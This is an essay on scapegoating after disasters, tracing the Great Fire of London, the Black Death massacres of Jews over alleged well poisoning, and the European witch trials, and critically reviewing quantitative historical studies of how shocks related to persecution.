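# Scapegoating in crises, from the Black Death to the backlash against AI

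## What scapegoating is and how it differs from deserved blame

Scapegoating is blaming and punishing a person or group for a harm they did not cause, or far more than their part in it deserves. It often follows a shock, a sudden harm to a whole community such as an epidemic, a failed harvest or a bank collapse. The people blamed often belong to an outgroup, a group that the majority regards as outsiders. Historians apply the word to the massacres of Jews during the Black Death and to the European witch trials. Since 2025, the word has also come up in arguments over artificial intelligence (AI), where people disagree about whether AI systems and the companies that build them deserve the blame they get.

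*A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (2012), by the psychologists Rothschild, Landau and colleagues, defines scapegoating as attributing "inordinate blame" for a bad outcome to a target. A scapegoat may be partly guilty under this definition, as under the one above.

Robert Hubert was innocent of starting the Great Fire of London. The fire broke out in Thomas Farriner's bakery in Pudding Lane soon after midnight on 2 September 1666. Over five days it burnt 13,200 houses and left 65,000 people homeless, according to Loveman in *Who discovered the Great Fire?* (2023). Hubert, a watchmaker's son from Rouen in France, confessed to having pushed a fireball through the bakery window. A jury convicted him, and he was hanged at Tyburn on 27 October. Afterwards, the captain of the ship that had brought him from Sweden testified that Hubert had reached England two days after the fire began, according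 to Clamp in *Robert Hubert and the Great Fire of London* (2022).

### The goat and the pharmakos

The word "scapegoat" comes from a loose Bible translation. In Leviticus 16 the priest Aaron casts lots over two goats. He sacrifices one to God. He lays both hands on the other's head, confesses the sins of the Israelites, and has a man lead it into the wilderness. The Hebrew text assigns this second goat to "Azazel". Most modern scholars take Azazel for a supernatural being, though Pinker's *A Goat to Go to Azazel* stresses that the meaning is unsettled. In 1530 William Tyndale translated the word as "scapegoote", the goat that escapes. The Greek and Latin translators had already read it as a description of the goat, as Tearle (2025) points out in *The Curious Origins of the Word ‘Scapegoat’*. It is less certain when people began to use "scapegoat" for a wrongly blamed person. The Wordorigins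 entry *scapegoat* (2021) finds the general sense only from the late eighteenth century, while Michigan State University Press' *Flesh Becomes Word*, a history of the expression, traces informal uses to the pornographic and plague literature of the 1600s.

Greek cities had a similar rite with a human victim, the *pharmakos*. *Scapegoat Rituals in Ancient Greece* (Bremmer, 1983) collects the evidence. At the Thargelia, a festival of Apollo, the Athenians drove out two men with figs around their necks, one to purify the city's men and the other its women. The people of Abdera gave a poor man an excellent dinner, led him around the walls and chased him over the border with stones. In Massilia, now Marseille, a poor man offered himself during a plague, and the city fed him for a year before casting him out. The victims of the actual rites were marginal people: the poor, the ugly, slaves and,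 in one place, a criminal. Ancient writers sometimes say the victims were killed, but Bremmer argues that the killings come from myth and later embellishment and that the real victims left the city alive. *'Frequently and Fundamentally Misapprehended'* (Davey, 2025) calls the evidence fragmentary and late, which leaves room for doubt. It also argues that the rite was less exotic than scholars have assumed, since it had a regular place in the Athenian calendar.

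Scapegoating in the modern sense requires an accusation and enough people who believe it, unlike the ritual in Leviticus. There, the goat was chosen by lot and accused of nothing, and the sins Aaron confessed over it were the people's own. *The Great Escape* (Gary, 2019), a commentary from a Jewish seminary, calls the biblical ritual the exact opposite of modern scapegoating because the worshippers remained responsible for what they did next.

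### Three routes to false blame

People arrive at a false accusation in different ways, and what would stop them differs too.

Misattribution is an honest mistake about what caused a harm. The diarist John Evelyn had no obvious stake in Hubert's guilt, but later in life he noted on an old letter that its writer was probably the father of the "villain" who had set fire to London.

Displacement means turning anger from its real source, which is out of reach or too powerful, onto an easier target. England was at war with France and the Netherlands in 1666, and Londoners who could strike at neither government attacked foreigners in the streets after the fire, an episode that Heritage of London Trust's *The Old Bailey* records. (That the war fed the violence is an inference, though a fairly safe one.)

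Deflection is deliberately blaming someone else to escape blame oneself. After Britain lost Minorca to the French in 1756, a court martial condemned Admiral John Byng. A naval history from the 1790s or soon after called him "the scapegoat of the ministry" and blamed the loss on the ministers' own negligence.

Social scientists have studied deflection less than one might expect. Yu (2025) observes that most network models treat punishment as emerging among equals, and builds a game-theoretic model in which a leader instead picks a target whose position makes them vulnerable.

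Scapegoating can come from an honest mistake or from an attempt to deflect blame, and the two differ in what the accuser believes. Someone who is honestly mistaken may drop the charge on seeing better evidence. A minister who needs a culprit already knows the charge is false, or does not care, so more evidence will not make him drop it. In practice the two occur together, because deflection succeeds only when an audience sincerely believes the false charge.

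Accountability is blame based on evidence of what the accused did and proportionate to it. It can be harsh, and the people who demand it can be furious. The accuser's state of mind doesn't determine whether blame is deserved, since even a spiteful rival may bring a true charge, and a crowd that kills an innocent man may sincerely believe he is guilty. Byng's case shows how close scapegoating and accountability can be. The same history that called him a scapegoat also called his encounter with the French squadron "scandalous". He may have fought badly and deserved some penalty, yet still have died for the government's failures.

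### Five questions to put to an accusation

Because the two can look alike from outside, it helps to ask the same things of every case:

1. Did the accused cause the harm, and how much of it?
2. What evidence did the accusers offer, and could any evidence have cleared the accused?
3. Was the punishment in proportion?
4. Could the accused defend themselves?
5. Who gained from the accusation?

Hubert's case is unusually clear because he was at sea or in Sweden when the fire started, so he could not have caused it. Most cases are harder. When a harm has many causes, the accused may have contributed to it, and the dispute is then about how much.

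The evidence against Hubert was his confession, together with his ability to find the ruins of the bakery and describe the building. Even then, there was evidence against his account, since he spoke of a window and the baker maintained that the bakery had none. The charge could at least be refuted by showing that Hubert had not reached England when the fire began. An accusation is much harder to refute if the accusers say that the crime was secret and that the culprit's denials are part of it, because they can make every fact fit. Those who blamed a Catholic conspiracy for the fire reasoned somewhat in this way. Although Hubert and his family were known Protestants, an anonymous book of 1667 pictured him trading a grenade with a Jesuit. In 1681, long after the captain's testimony, a plaque went up on the site of the bakery naming Hubert as the agent of "barbarous papists". According to London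 Museum's *Great Fire Pudding Lane plaque*, it came down under the Catholic king James II and went back up in 1689, after Protestants had taken the throne. It seems to have been removed for good in the eighteenth century, when so many people were stopping to read it that they blocked the street.

Whether a punishment is proportionate matters mainly in cases like Byng's, where the accused did something but was punished for much more. If the accused is innocent, any punishment wrongs him.

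Hubert had a chance to defend himself at trial, which many scapegoats never get, but he used it to insist on his guilt. Executed Today, a website on the history of executions, quotes the Lord Chancellor, Clarendon, who reported that the Chief Justice told the King Hubert's talk was so disjointed "that he did not believe him guilty". Clarendon himself thought Hubert a "poor distracted wretch" who was tired of living. The jury still convicted him on his own word. Formal rights could also be weak protection. English law entitled a French defendant to a jury with as many Frenchmen as Englishmen on it. The Power of Petitioning's *French citizens Lewis Sulpice Jonquier and Martin Corbonell plead to be tried* describes two men who had to petition for such a jury at the Old Bailey in 1670 or 1671 because the court had not provided one.

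The indictment casts doubt on Clarendon's further claim that no one had accused Hubert. Fire of London's *Transcript from trial record of Robert Hubert* (2016) lists seven names under the charge, including Thomas Farriner the baker, his son, his daughter Hanna and Thomas Dagger, whom Loveman identifies as Farriner's journeyman. If Hubert had not started the fire, the most likely culprit was a careless baker. Loveman concludes that the survivors of the household united to clear themselves by supporting the case against Hubert. That gave them a strong motive to lie, but it doesn't prove that they did. They swore repeatedly that the oven had been cold, and they may have believed it. Someone usually gains from a true accusation too, so the fact that someone gained is a reason to check the evidence but cannot replace it.

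### True grievances, false targets and the language of innocence

The Londoners who wanted someone to hang had lost their homes. Scapegoating commonly follows a real injury, which helps explain why people blame the wrong target. Rothschild and colleagues argue that a disaster without a clear cause threatens people's sense of control over their lives, and that a culprit restores some of it because people can act against a culprit but not against chance. They add, following the psychologist Peter Glick, that the target has to seem both capable of the harm and willing to do it, since blaming a group that seems too weak would not explain the disaster. So accusers tend to choose people about whom damaging claims are already believable, such as Frenchmen in a city at war with France.

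Guilt can have the same effect. In a later experiment, reported in *Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group*, Rothschild, Landau and colleagues gave participants different accounts of why working-class Americans were suffering. One account blamed the participants' own group, another blamed an outside group, and a third left the cause unknown. The researchers proposed that people can relieve guilt over what their own group has done by becoming outraged at illegal immigrants on behalf of the workers, whose hardship is real.

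This pairing easily leads to two mistakes. People may treat the suffering as proof that the accused is guilty, or they may dismiss the complaint once they have shown that the accused is innocent, even though the houses did burn.

The vocabulary makes matters worse, because the word "scapegoat" already implies a verdict. Calling Byng a scapegoat acquitted him, at least in part, and accused the ministers. A guilty person can use the word to shift blame in the same way. "Witch hunt" is stronger. Nobody ever raised a storm by sorcery, so a suspect who uses the phrase implies that the offence itself is imaginary. In 1973, White House aides let it be known that President Nixon regarded the Senate's Watergate hearings as a political witch hunt. A tape released the next year recorded him approving a plan to obstruct the investigation. Many people who use these words are telling the truth, but the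 only way to find out is to examine causes and evidence, as one would for the original charge.

### How researchers test whether a shock raised persecution

A single case can show that a crowd punished the wrong man, but not that disasters make persecution more common, because people also attack minorities in ordinary years. To test the general claim, historians and economists compare places that a disaster hit hard with places that it hit less.

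Suppose a late frost ruins the harvest around a hundred towns and spares the fields around a hundred others. In the ten years before the frost, mobs attacked a minority in four towns in each group. In the ten years after, they did so in fourteen of the ruined towns and six of the spared ones. That is an increase of ten in the ruined group and two in the spared group. The increase in the spared group is an estimate of what would have happened without the frost, so the researcher attributes the difference, eight towns, to the frost. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It compares each group with its own past because some towns were more hostile than others to begin with.

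The calculation holds only if the two groups would have changed alike without the frost. Weather appeals to researchers because hatred of a minority does not cause it. Epidemics are harder to use because merchants and ships carry disease, so it may reach trading towns first. Those towns may also have had larger minorities, and clerks who kept better records of violence. A researcher who ignored this could mistake better records for more violence. Researchers usually address the problem by comparing towns of similar size and region where the minority was present before the shock.

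News can also distort the comparison between hard-hit and lightly hit places. If townspeople hear that plague is coming and attack their neighbours before anyone falls ill, fear has affected the lightly hit places too, and the comparison will understate its effect. When a shock strikes everywhere about equally, as a national banking crisis may, there is little to compare.

Even a clean result shows only how many more attacks came with a worse shock, on average, and explains little about any particular mob. Honest error, displaced anger, a mayor's deliberate lie, or greed with the disaster as a pretext could all produce the same fourteen towns. To tell these apart, historians have to read what the attackers wrote and said, and see who ended up with the victims' property. The result also can't establish that the victims were innocent, since attacks on people who really had hoarded grain might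 also rise after a bad harvest. Determining whether the accused caused the harm requires separate evidence, of the kind that the ship's captain brought to London too late.

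## The Black Death and the charge of well poisoning, 1348–1351

Plague reached Europe in October 1347, when infected ships from the Black Sea docked at Messina in Sicily. By 1352 it had killed between 30 and 50 per cent of the population. Nobody at the time could have known that the cause was a bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, which researchers have since found in the teeth of medieval skeletons. Physicians blamed bad air and the planets, and preachers blamed sin. Many people accused Jews of poisoning the wells. The killings that followed were the largest massacres of Jews before the Holocaust, according to *Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019).

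### From the lepers' plot to Strasbourg

The accusation of well poisoning was older than the plague. In 1321 officials in southern France arrested lepers on a charge of poisoning wells to kill or infect the healthy. Some confessed under torture, and as they did, the alleged plot grew to include Jews, who had supposedly hired the lepers, and the Muslim king of Granada, who had supposedly paid for it. The authorities burned many lepers, and Jews died as well.

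In the spring of 1348 plague was moving through Provence. On the night of 12–13 April, at the start of Holy Week, attackers in Toulon pillaged the Jewish street and killed 40 people. The plague was probably the reason, although Easter was a dangerous time for Jews in any year. Accusers had not yet settled on a culprit, and in Narbonne they said that beggars had poisoned the wells. Macmillan's textbook *The Black Death and European Jews* describes how accusers in France tortured beggars into confessing and then burned them.

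The case against the Jews took shape in Savoy that September. At the castle of Chillon, on Lake Geneva, officials tortured Jewish prisoners until they admitted to poisoning wells. One of them, a surgeon named Balavigny, said that a Jew from Toledo had sent him the poison with written orders to use it. Such a confession convicted the man who made it and also pointed to accomplices whom officials elsewhere could arrest and torture.

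News of the confessions travelled by letter. According to the economists Voigtländer and Voth, a council typically learned of the supposed danger from another town and then ordered its own Jews burned. Heinrich of Diessenhoven, a canon of Constance, kept a dated list of the killings, which Brown reprints in *The Black Death Source Pack*. It records killings at Stuttgart and Memmingen in November 1348, at Lindau, Reutlingen and Esslingen in December, and at Basel, Speyer and Ulm in January 1349. By the end of September, Heinrich was writing that all the Jews between Cologne and Austria were dead. He exaggerated. For instance, he says the Jews of Zurich were burned, but Voigtländer and Voth say the city only expelled them.

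Heinrich had no doubt that the charge was true. He relied on a rumour and on later confessions by Jews and some Christians, several of whom confessed on the wheel. He also wrote that the councillors of Zofingen, in what is now Switzerland, searched for poison and found some in the house of a Jew called Trostli. They satisfied themselves "by experiment" that it was real, but Heinrich does not describe how they tested it.

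In Basel the council at first did not want to attack the Jews. Citizens marched to the city hall and made the councillors swear to burn the Jews, as Voigtländer and Voth recount in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012). In January 1349 the city shut about 600 Jews in a wooden house built for the purpose on an island in the Rhine and set fire to it. Heinrich adds that the citizens first took the babies away and baptised them.

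Strasbourg's council held out longer, arguing that it could not kill people on hearsay. A crowd led by the butchers' and tanners' guilds overthrew it, and the new council arrested the Jews. On 14 February 1349 the townspeople burned them on a platform in the Jewish cemetery. *A Medieval Counterfactual* (The Counterfactual History Review, 2014) quotes the local chronicler Jakob Twinger von Königshofen, who put their number at about two thousand and wrote that the town spared those who accepted baptism. By some accounts a thousand did, which would halve the number of dead. Königshofen was a small child in 1349 and wrote decades later, so these figures are all uncertain.

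Plague did not reach Strasbourg until that summer, so the people who lit the fire were trying to prevent deaths rather than avenge them.

### Clement VI's rebuttal

Pope Clement VI issued two bulls, or formal papal letters, against the killings and the charge of well poisoning. In September 1348 he argued that the Jews could not be the cause of the plague, because it "has afflicted and afflicts the Jews themselves", and because it was also killing peoples who had never lived alongside Jews. A modern estimate that plague killed about 50% of the Jews in Marseille and 55% of the city as a whole supports his first argument. The medical faculties of Paris and Montpellier also rejected the poison story.

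His argument was sound, but it changed very little. Jedwab and colleagues count 16 persecutions in their sample before the bull and 42 after, and they doubt that the bull had any influence beyond Avignon, where Clement lived. After the papacy moved there in 1309, many Christians came to see the pope as a puppet of the French king. Distant bishops made their own decisions, and the lower clergy were often more hostile to Jews than their superiors.

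The charge was also hard to refute. Heinrich believed that Jews had corrupted Christians into spreading the poison for them, which could explain deaths in a country without Jews. It was harder to explain why Jews also died of the plague, but a town that acted against its Jews before the plague arrived had not seen such deaths. Its council could answer the pope's reasoning with a neighbour's letter reporting confessions. The councillors could not check those confessions and may not have wanted to.

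### Did a deadlier plague bring more persecution?

Jedwab and colleagues found that towns with higher plague death rates were less likely to persecute their Jews. They identified 363 towns in Western Europe that had a Jewish community when the plague arrived, and could find a death rate for 124 of them. Of these, 58 (47%) persecuted their Jews between 1347 and 1352. Pogroms (violent attacks on the community) took place in 53 towns and expulsions in 13, including eight towns that had both.

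In the six years before the plague, the chance of a persecution in a typical town of the sample was no more than a few per cent. The plague therefore made persecution much more common overall, as cold weather also did between 1100 and 1800. Within the plague years, however, the worst-hit towns persecuted less than the others. The researchers fitted a straight line to the data:

probability of persecution = 0.831 − 0.009 × mortality in per cent

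For a town that lost 20% of its people, the line gives 0.831 − 0.180 = 0.651, or about 65%. For a town that lost 60%, it gives 0.831 − 0.540 = 0.291, or about 29%. The towns scatter widely around this line, and mortality accounts for only about 12% of the variation between them.

When the researchers used a curve instead of a straight line, which cannot both rise and fall, the probability of persecution rose from about 40% in towns that the plague barely touched to about 80% in towns that lost 16% of their people. It then fell almost steadily, reaching zero at 80% mortality. The rise is less certain than the fall, because three quarters of the towns lost at least a quarter of their people, so few lie on the rising part of the curve. The curve's starting point also depends partly on a single town that had no plague deaths and no persecution.

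Jedwab and colleagues explain this pattern with two opposing effects. As more people died, the survivors had more reason to hate whoever they held responsible, but the town also had more need of its Jews' credit and taxes. The Church restricted lending at interest by Christians, so many towns depended on Jewish lenders, and Jews paid special taxes. Both were harder to do without when trade collapsed. Economists use the term complementarity for cases where a minority supplies services that the majority needs and cannot easily replace, which gives the majority a reason to protect it. On this account, blame outweighed the need for Jewish services where the plague was mild, but that need grew to match it as deaths rose. The researchers' best example is Regensburg, in Bavaria, where Jews lent on a large scale to princes, churchmen and merchants, and the community survived the plague years.

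### Testing the result

Trade spreads disease, so the worst-hit towns may have differed from the others in more than their death rates. Jedwab and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that affected how many people died in a town but had no other influence on whether the town attacked its Jews. Comparing towns on such a factor lets researchers isolate differences in mortality that arose more or less by chance.

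They used two measures. The first was how easily travellers could reach a town from Messina, where the plague landed, after allowing for how well connected the town was in general. The second was the number of months between October 1347 and the town's first infection. Both predict mortality because the plague was deadliest early on. With each month it took to reach a town, it killed on average about 0.9 per cent less of the town's population.

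| Method | Change in probability for each extra 1% of mortality | Implied change between 20% and 60% mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, nothing else considered | −0.009 | −36 percentage points |
| Allowing for 27 other characteristics of the town | −0.005 | −20 points |
| Access from Messina as the instrument | −0.016 | −64 points |
| Month of infection as the instrument | −0.028 | −112 points |

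All the estimates are negative, which is reassuring, but a probability cannot fall by 112 percentage points. Either the relationship is not linear over that range, or the month of infection affected persecution in some way other than through the number of deaths.

The Chillon confessions may help explain why towns with deadlier epidemics were less likely to persecute Jews. Towns that caught the plague before September 1348, many of them in the south, had a deadly epidemic but no letters about Jewish poisoners, while towns that caught it later had a milder epidemic and the accusation was already circulating. When the researchers controlled for whether the plague came after the confessions, the estimate shrank to −0.007. It shrank to −0.005 when they also controlled for distance from the ten towns that first received warning letters. The rumour therefore seems to explain only part of the pattern.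 The researchers put the true figure between −0.006 and −0.019, and the end of that range closer to zero looks safer.

The data have other weaknesses. Only 72 of the 124 death rates rest on numerical estimates of mortality. The researchers derived the rest from records of how many people had died or fled, or from chroniclers' descriptions, so that "highly depopulated" became 66%. With only the 72 towns, the line still falls, by 0.007 for each 1% of mortality. The researchers know the size of the Jewish community in only 30 towns. They also had to estimate the date of infection for 29 towns from neighbouring places, which makes it hard to say how many attacks came before the plague, as Strasbourg's did. They found three likely and two possible cases, and leaving these out made no difference.

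### Did usefulness protect the Jews?

The evidence that persecution became less likely as mortality rose is stronger than the evidence that economic need explains this. As the theory predicts, the probability of persecution fell faster in the 51 towns where the sources mention Jewish moneylenders, by 1.4 percentage points for each extra point of mortality, compared with 0.6 in other towns. But at zero mortality, the estimated probability was about 60 points higher in the moneylending towns. At 40% mortality, which is close to the average, it was still about 28 points higher (60 − 0.8 × 40). The two groups would be equally likely to persecute only if the plague killed about three quarters of the population.

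Taken at face value, the evidence suggests that moneylending put Jews in more danger in nearly every town, and that the extra danger shrank as the plague's death toll rose. Record-keeping may explain some of this apparent extra danger, since a well-documented community is more likely to leave evidence of both its lending and its destruction.

The line may fall for other reasons. Perhaps the worst-hit towns had too few healthy people left to organise an attack. Jedwab and colleagues reply that a pogrom took little organising, and that the line is just as steep without the towns that lost at least half their people. Or perhaps people in these towns stopped believing the charge as they watched their Jewish neighbours die. The researchers discount this, partly because the pope persuaded so few, but people could have seen these deaths for themselves without being persuaded by the pope. If this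 explanation were right, the line should fall less steeply in towns where Jews lived in a separate quarter, out of sight. The researchers found no such difference, although a separate quarter may also be a sign of a larger community, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Belief seems to have mattered as well. In the 10% of towns closest to Chillon, high mortality gave Jews no measurable protection. The same was true in towns near places where Christians in the thirteenth century had accused Jews of murdering children for their blood. But each of these comparisons depends on about a dozen towns, and the researchers made 38 such comparisons in their main tables, so a few apparent effects would probably have arisen by chance.

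### Who led the killings

In *The Black Death and the Burning of Jews* (2007), Samuel Cohn found from the chronicles that mayors, nobles who commanded castles, and town councils run by the leading families had decided on the massacres, and that peasants and artisans had not driven them. Historians had previously blamed panicking mobs. Finley and Koyama (2016), in *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, quote Cohn's list of sixteen places, including Basel, Bern, Freiburg, Mainz and Zofingen, where the authorities supplied "proof" of poisoning. Notaries recorded the accusations, and courts examined the evidence and gave verdicts.

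Much of Heinrich's chronicle also suggests that the killings were planned rather than the work of a frenzied mob. The people of Constance locked up the city's Jews on 4 January 1349 and burned 330 of them on 3 March, in a house they had built for the purpose.

Basel and Strasbourg fit Cohn's argument less well. He correctly points out that Strasbourg's rulers formally sentenced the Jews to death, but a crowd had just put those rulers in office. Basel is also on his list, but in Voigtländer and Voth's account the citizens forced the council to act. Neither crowd was simply a mob of the poor. Guildsmen led the Strasbourg crowd, and some of them saw Jews as business rivals. Nobles there had also turned against the old council.

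The figures that Jedwab and colleagues collected do not settle who started the pogroms. Among 45 towns that had a pogrom and no expulsion, a mob started the violence in 11. Councils could have started it in many of the others, in line with Cohn's account, but many of the records are short and may not mention who began it. The authorities tried to prevent an attack in 11 towns and succeeded in three. Jedwab and colleagues suggest that leaders who faced an angry population may have organised the massacre themselves to keep control of it, which would reconcile the accounts. Finley and Koyama think that most local authorities in the Holy Roman Empire neither started nor supported the pogroms, but made only feeble attempts to stop them.

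Debt is the other traditional explanation, and Königshofen gave it too. After the burning, Strasbourg's council cancelled all debts owed to the Jews and divided their cash among the working men. "The money was indeed the thing that killed the Jews," he wrote, in a passage that appears in Jewish Currents' *The Plague and the Jews of Strasbourg*. He thought they would have lived if they had been poor and the feudal lords had not been in debt to them. The high rate of persecution in moneylending towns fits his view. It also fits that high mortality protected Jews less in towns that caught the plague in April, May or October, when many farmers had to take out or repay loans. But Easter falls in the same spring months, so religious hatred could explain part of this pattern.

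Debt cannot be the whole explanation, because people had owed money to Jews for generations without burning them. The accusation was new, and it made killing a whole community look like self-defence. Many of those who joined in, including Heinrich's neighbours, probably believed it, so their part in the killing was misattribution. Others knew what they stood to gain and had no need to believe in the poison. In several cases Emperor Charles IV arranged in advance what would happen to the Jews' houses and goods if there was a riot.

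### Who had the right to protect them

The Holy Roman Empire, which covered Germany and its neighbours, was divided among princes, bishops and self-governing cities under an emperor of limited power. The Jews legally belonged to the emperor, who protected and taxed them, but bishops and city councils often disputed his right to the tax. The published version of *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms* (Finley and Koyama, 2018) found that Jewish communities under archbishops, bishops and free cities suffered worse violence than those under the emperor.

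The earlier version of the paper uses records of 340 Jewish communities, each scored from 1 (spared) to 5 (destroyed). All but 37 suffered some form of persecution. Scores were roughly a sixth to a quarter higher where a bishop, archbishop or free city challenged the emperor's authority.

Their explanation is a simple model of taxation in which lenders do less business the more tax they pay. A ruler with sole rights over the lenders raises the most money by taking half of their return. If two rulers tax the same lenders independently, each takes a third, because each ignores how his tax reduces the other's income. Together they take two thirds of the return, and the lenders lend a third less than they would under one ruler. Each ruler collects only four ninths of what a sole ruler would, so he has less to lose if a crowd attacks the lenders and less reason to protect them.

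A minority's usefulness seems to have protected it only where the people who profited from it had the power to act. In 1349 Duke Albrecht of Austria sheltered 330 Jews in his castle at Kyburg, near Winterthur. According to Brown's text of Heinrich, the citizens of the imperial towns wrote to him that if his own judges did not burn the Jews, the citizens would. The duke gave the order, and the Jews died on 18 September. Charles IV protected the Jews of Bohemia, where he was strong, but he signed away his rights over the Jews of Frankfurt, Nuremberg and Worms, and the townspeople then massacred them.

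Regensburg does not fit the pattern, because it was a free city and the seat of a bishop, yet its Jews survived. Wealth may also explain both the quarrels over taxing Jews and the attacks on them, since rulers would have quarrelled most where there was most to tax, and a rich community was worth robbing. Finley and Koyama control for signs of wealth but have no figures for what the lenders earned.

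### Six centuries later

Most of the killing was over by 1351. Some towns soon offered tax breaks to attract Jews back, and Jews returned to Nuremberg within a short time. Paul Freedman, a Yale historian interviewed in Moment's *Why Were Jews Blamed for the Black Death?*, regards the massacres as one stage in a long decline for the Jews of Christian Europe and "not a turning point".

Voigtländer and Voth tested whether the hatred persisted in the same places. They took 325 places in Germany with a documented medieval Jewish community and compared those that had attacked Jews during the plague with those that had not. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in the places with a medieval pogrom, and the Nazi Party's vote share in 1928 was 1.5 times as high. People in these places also wrote more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, attacks on synagogues were more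 common there in 1938, and the Nazis deported a larger share of their Jewish residents.

Voigtländer and Voth think that parents and local customs passed the hatred on, even through centuries when few Jews lived in these towns. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 massacre every year until 1968. The link is weaker in places where outsiders came and went: the trading cities of the Hanseatic League in the north, the more open trading cities of the south, and cities that grew quickly after 1750. This is what one would expect if families who stayed in the same place passed the hatred down.

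One objection is that a pogrom in 1349 is a poor measure of hatred, because it also depended on how badly the plague struck, who ruled the town and whether a letter had arrived. If these differences were due to luck, they would weaken the link with the 1920s rather than create it. But some may stem from lasting features of a town, such as its wealth or form of government, which could have encouraged violence in both periods. Voigtländer and Voth allowed for economic, geographical and political differences, and the link remained.

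Neighbouring towns also tend to resemble one another, so 325 places are not 325 independent pieces of evidence. If one region was more antisemitic than another in both periods, the study could find a link even if no town had handed down an antisemitism of its own. But Voigtländer and Voth point out that many of the towns that killed their Jews lay only a few kilometres from towns that left them alone. They concede that they cannot tell hatred of Jews from hatred of minorities in general, because Jews were the largest minority in Germany in both periods.

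The Nazi Party won 2.6% of the national vote in 1928, so a share 1.5 times as high means a difference of only about one percentage point. Most voters in the towns that had burned their Jewish residents chose another party that year, as did most voters elsewhere.

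## The witch trials: how they spread and how they ended, 1450–1750

Unlike the Jews of Strasbourg, who had been a separate community with their own faith and cemetery, most of the people European courts executed for witchcraft in later centuries were Christians who had lived among their accusers for years. Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, give the historians' consensus that courts tried 100,000 to 110,000 people between about 1400 and 1750 and executed about half of them. Older estimates are much higher. Oster (2004), in *Witchcraft, Weather and Economic Growth in Renaissance Europe*, still wrote of as many as a million executions, about twenty times the present estimate.

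The economists Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 defendants in witch trials across 21 countries. About 60% of them stood trial between 1560 and 1630, and more than half within 300 miles of Strasbourg. Germany had 38% of the defendants, and Switzerland, with a population of only about a million, had 23%. The records are patchy. For instance, they include just 12 defendants from Poland, where historians know of hundreds of trials.

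At least three quarters of the accused were women, many of them poor, old or widowed, although in Normandy and Iceland most were men. The accused were seldom an outgroup in the ordinary sense, since most belonged, at least formally, to the same church as their prosecutors, and nearly every village had someone with a reputation for magic. Unlike the group blamed for the Black Death in 1348, the witch-hunters' secret sect of Devil-worshippers was imaginary, so anyone could be accused of belonging to it.

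### From a dead cow to a list of names

Villagers had believed in harmful magic for centuries before courts prosecuted it on a large scale. The medieval Church dismissed much of it as illusion, and in 1258 Pope Alexander IV issued a rule to prevent prosecutions for witchcraft. During the fifteenth century, theologians came to believe that witches had made a pact with the Devil and were conspiring against Christian society. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, set out this belief in *Malleus maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Witches") in 1487, along with instructions for interrogating suspects.

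A trial usually began with a misfortune, such as a sick child or hail on the vines. The family thought of someone who might bear them a grudge, and somebody went to the authorities, perhaps years later, after more misfortunes. In 1611 Jacques Jean Thiébaud of Montbéliard, now in eastern France, was charged with killing his neighbours' animals, including a red mare and several cows, and with making a woman named Marguerite Fillon ill. Johnson and Koyama (2014) quote the judgment against him in *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France*.

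The neighbours complained of harm, but the judges also wanted to know about the Devil. According to the judgment, Thiébaud had taken a devil named Grappin as his master, accepted his mark and powders, and gone to the sabbath, a night-time gathering of witches.

In most of continental Europe, a judge needed two eyewitnesses or a confession to convict someone of a capital crime. Even when a court could establish that a cow had died, it could not find an honest witness to a pact with the Devil, so the judge needed a confession, and the law let him use torture to obtain it. Under the criminal code that Emperor Charles V issued in 1532, however, judges were supposed to avoid leading questions and seek details that "no innocent person can know", which they could then check. A judge who followed these rules could hardly have convicted anyone of flying to a witches' sabbath.

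Writers on demons called witchcraft an excepted crime, so grave and so well hidden that judges did not have to follow normal procedure. The French jurist Jean Bodin reckoned that courts following it would punish fewer than one witch in a million. Many local judges agreed, and they repeated the torture or suggested the answers. Pierre de Lancre, a magistrate from Bordeaux, accepted the testimony of children as young as six.

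Finally, the interrogators asked for accomplices, as officials in Savoy had done in 1348. Someone who confessed to killing a cow by magic could have acted alone, but anyone who confessed to attending a sabbath must have seen other people there. Prisoners kept naming people until the interrogators stopped questioning them.

### How one confession became a hunt

Whether a case stayed small depended on how many new confessions each confession produced. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that everyone who confesses names five people, that the court arrests half of those named, and that 80% of those arrested confess under torture:

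5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2

If each confession leads to two more, a single confession produces 2 in the first round, 4 in the second, 8 in the third, 16 in the fourth and 32 in the fifth. By then 63 people have confessed, including the first.

Now suppose that the court gives up torture, and only 10% of those arrested confess:

5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

It now takes four confessions to produce one more, so the hunt dies out, even if the villagers are as frightened as before and the few prisoners who confess still name five people each. In this example, a hunt grows if more than 40% of those arrested confess and shrinks if fewer do. The court could also stop it by arresting fewer of the people named. If 80% of prisoners still confessed under torture, the court would have to arrest fewer than one in four.

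Real hunts could not keep doubling, because prisoners named the same people again and a small place soon ran out of suspects. Some still killed a large share of the local population. Johnson and Koyama note that the monastery of Obermarchtal in south-western Germany ruled about 350 adults, and that its court executed more than 50 people between 1586 and 1588 and another 30 later. ProSocial World, a group that publishes on cultural evolution, reports that about 500 people, a fifth of the population, died on the lands of the abbey of St Maximin, near Trier.

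As a hunt grew, the accusations also reached people of higher rank. In 1589 the city of Trier burned Dietrich Flade, a judge who had earlier been a keen witch-hunter. Once prisoners were naming judges, other judges had a personal reason to question how reliable the accusations were.

Greed seems to have been a weaker motive in the witch trials than it was in Strasbourg. Most suspects owned little, and trials were expensive. The trial of Catherine Jeannot in 1652 cost about 480 francs. But much of that went in fees to the people who ran it, so some of them did earn a living from witch trials.

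### Cold weather and hunger

The historian Wolfgang Behringer argued that bad weather set off many of the accusations. The worst decades of witch-hunting came during the Little Ice Age, a long cold period in which harvests often failed, and people believed that witches could raise hail and frost. After an unusually cold May in 1626, for example, peasants around the Franconian town of Zeil again demanded action against witches.

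Oster tested the idea by comparing temperatures with the number of trials in 11 regions of Europe, decade by decade, from 1520 to 1770. When the temperature fell by one standard deviation (a typical swing for the region), trials rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The link remained when she compared regions only within the same decade, which removes the effect of anything that struck all of Europe at once. But temperature and a simple time trend together accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variation in trials, and her data did not include Germany.

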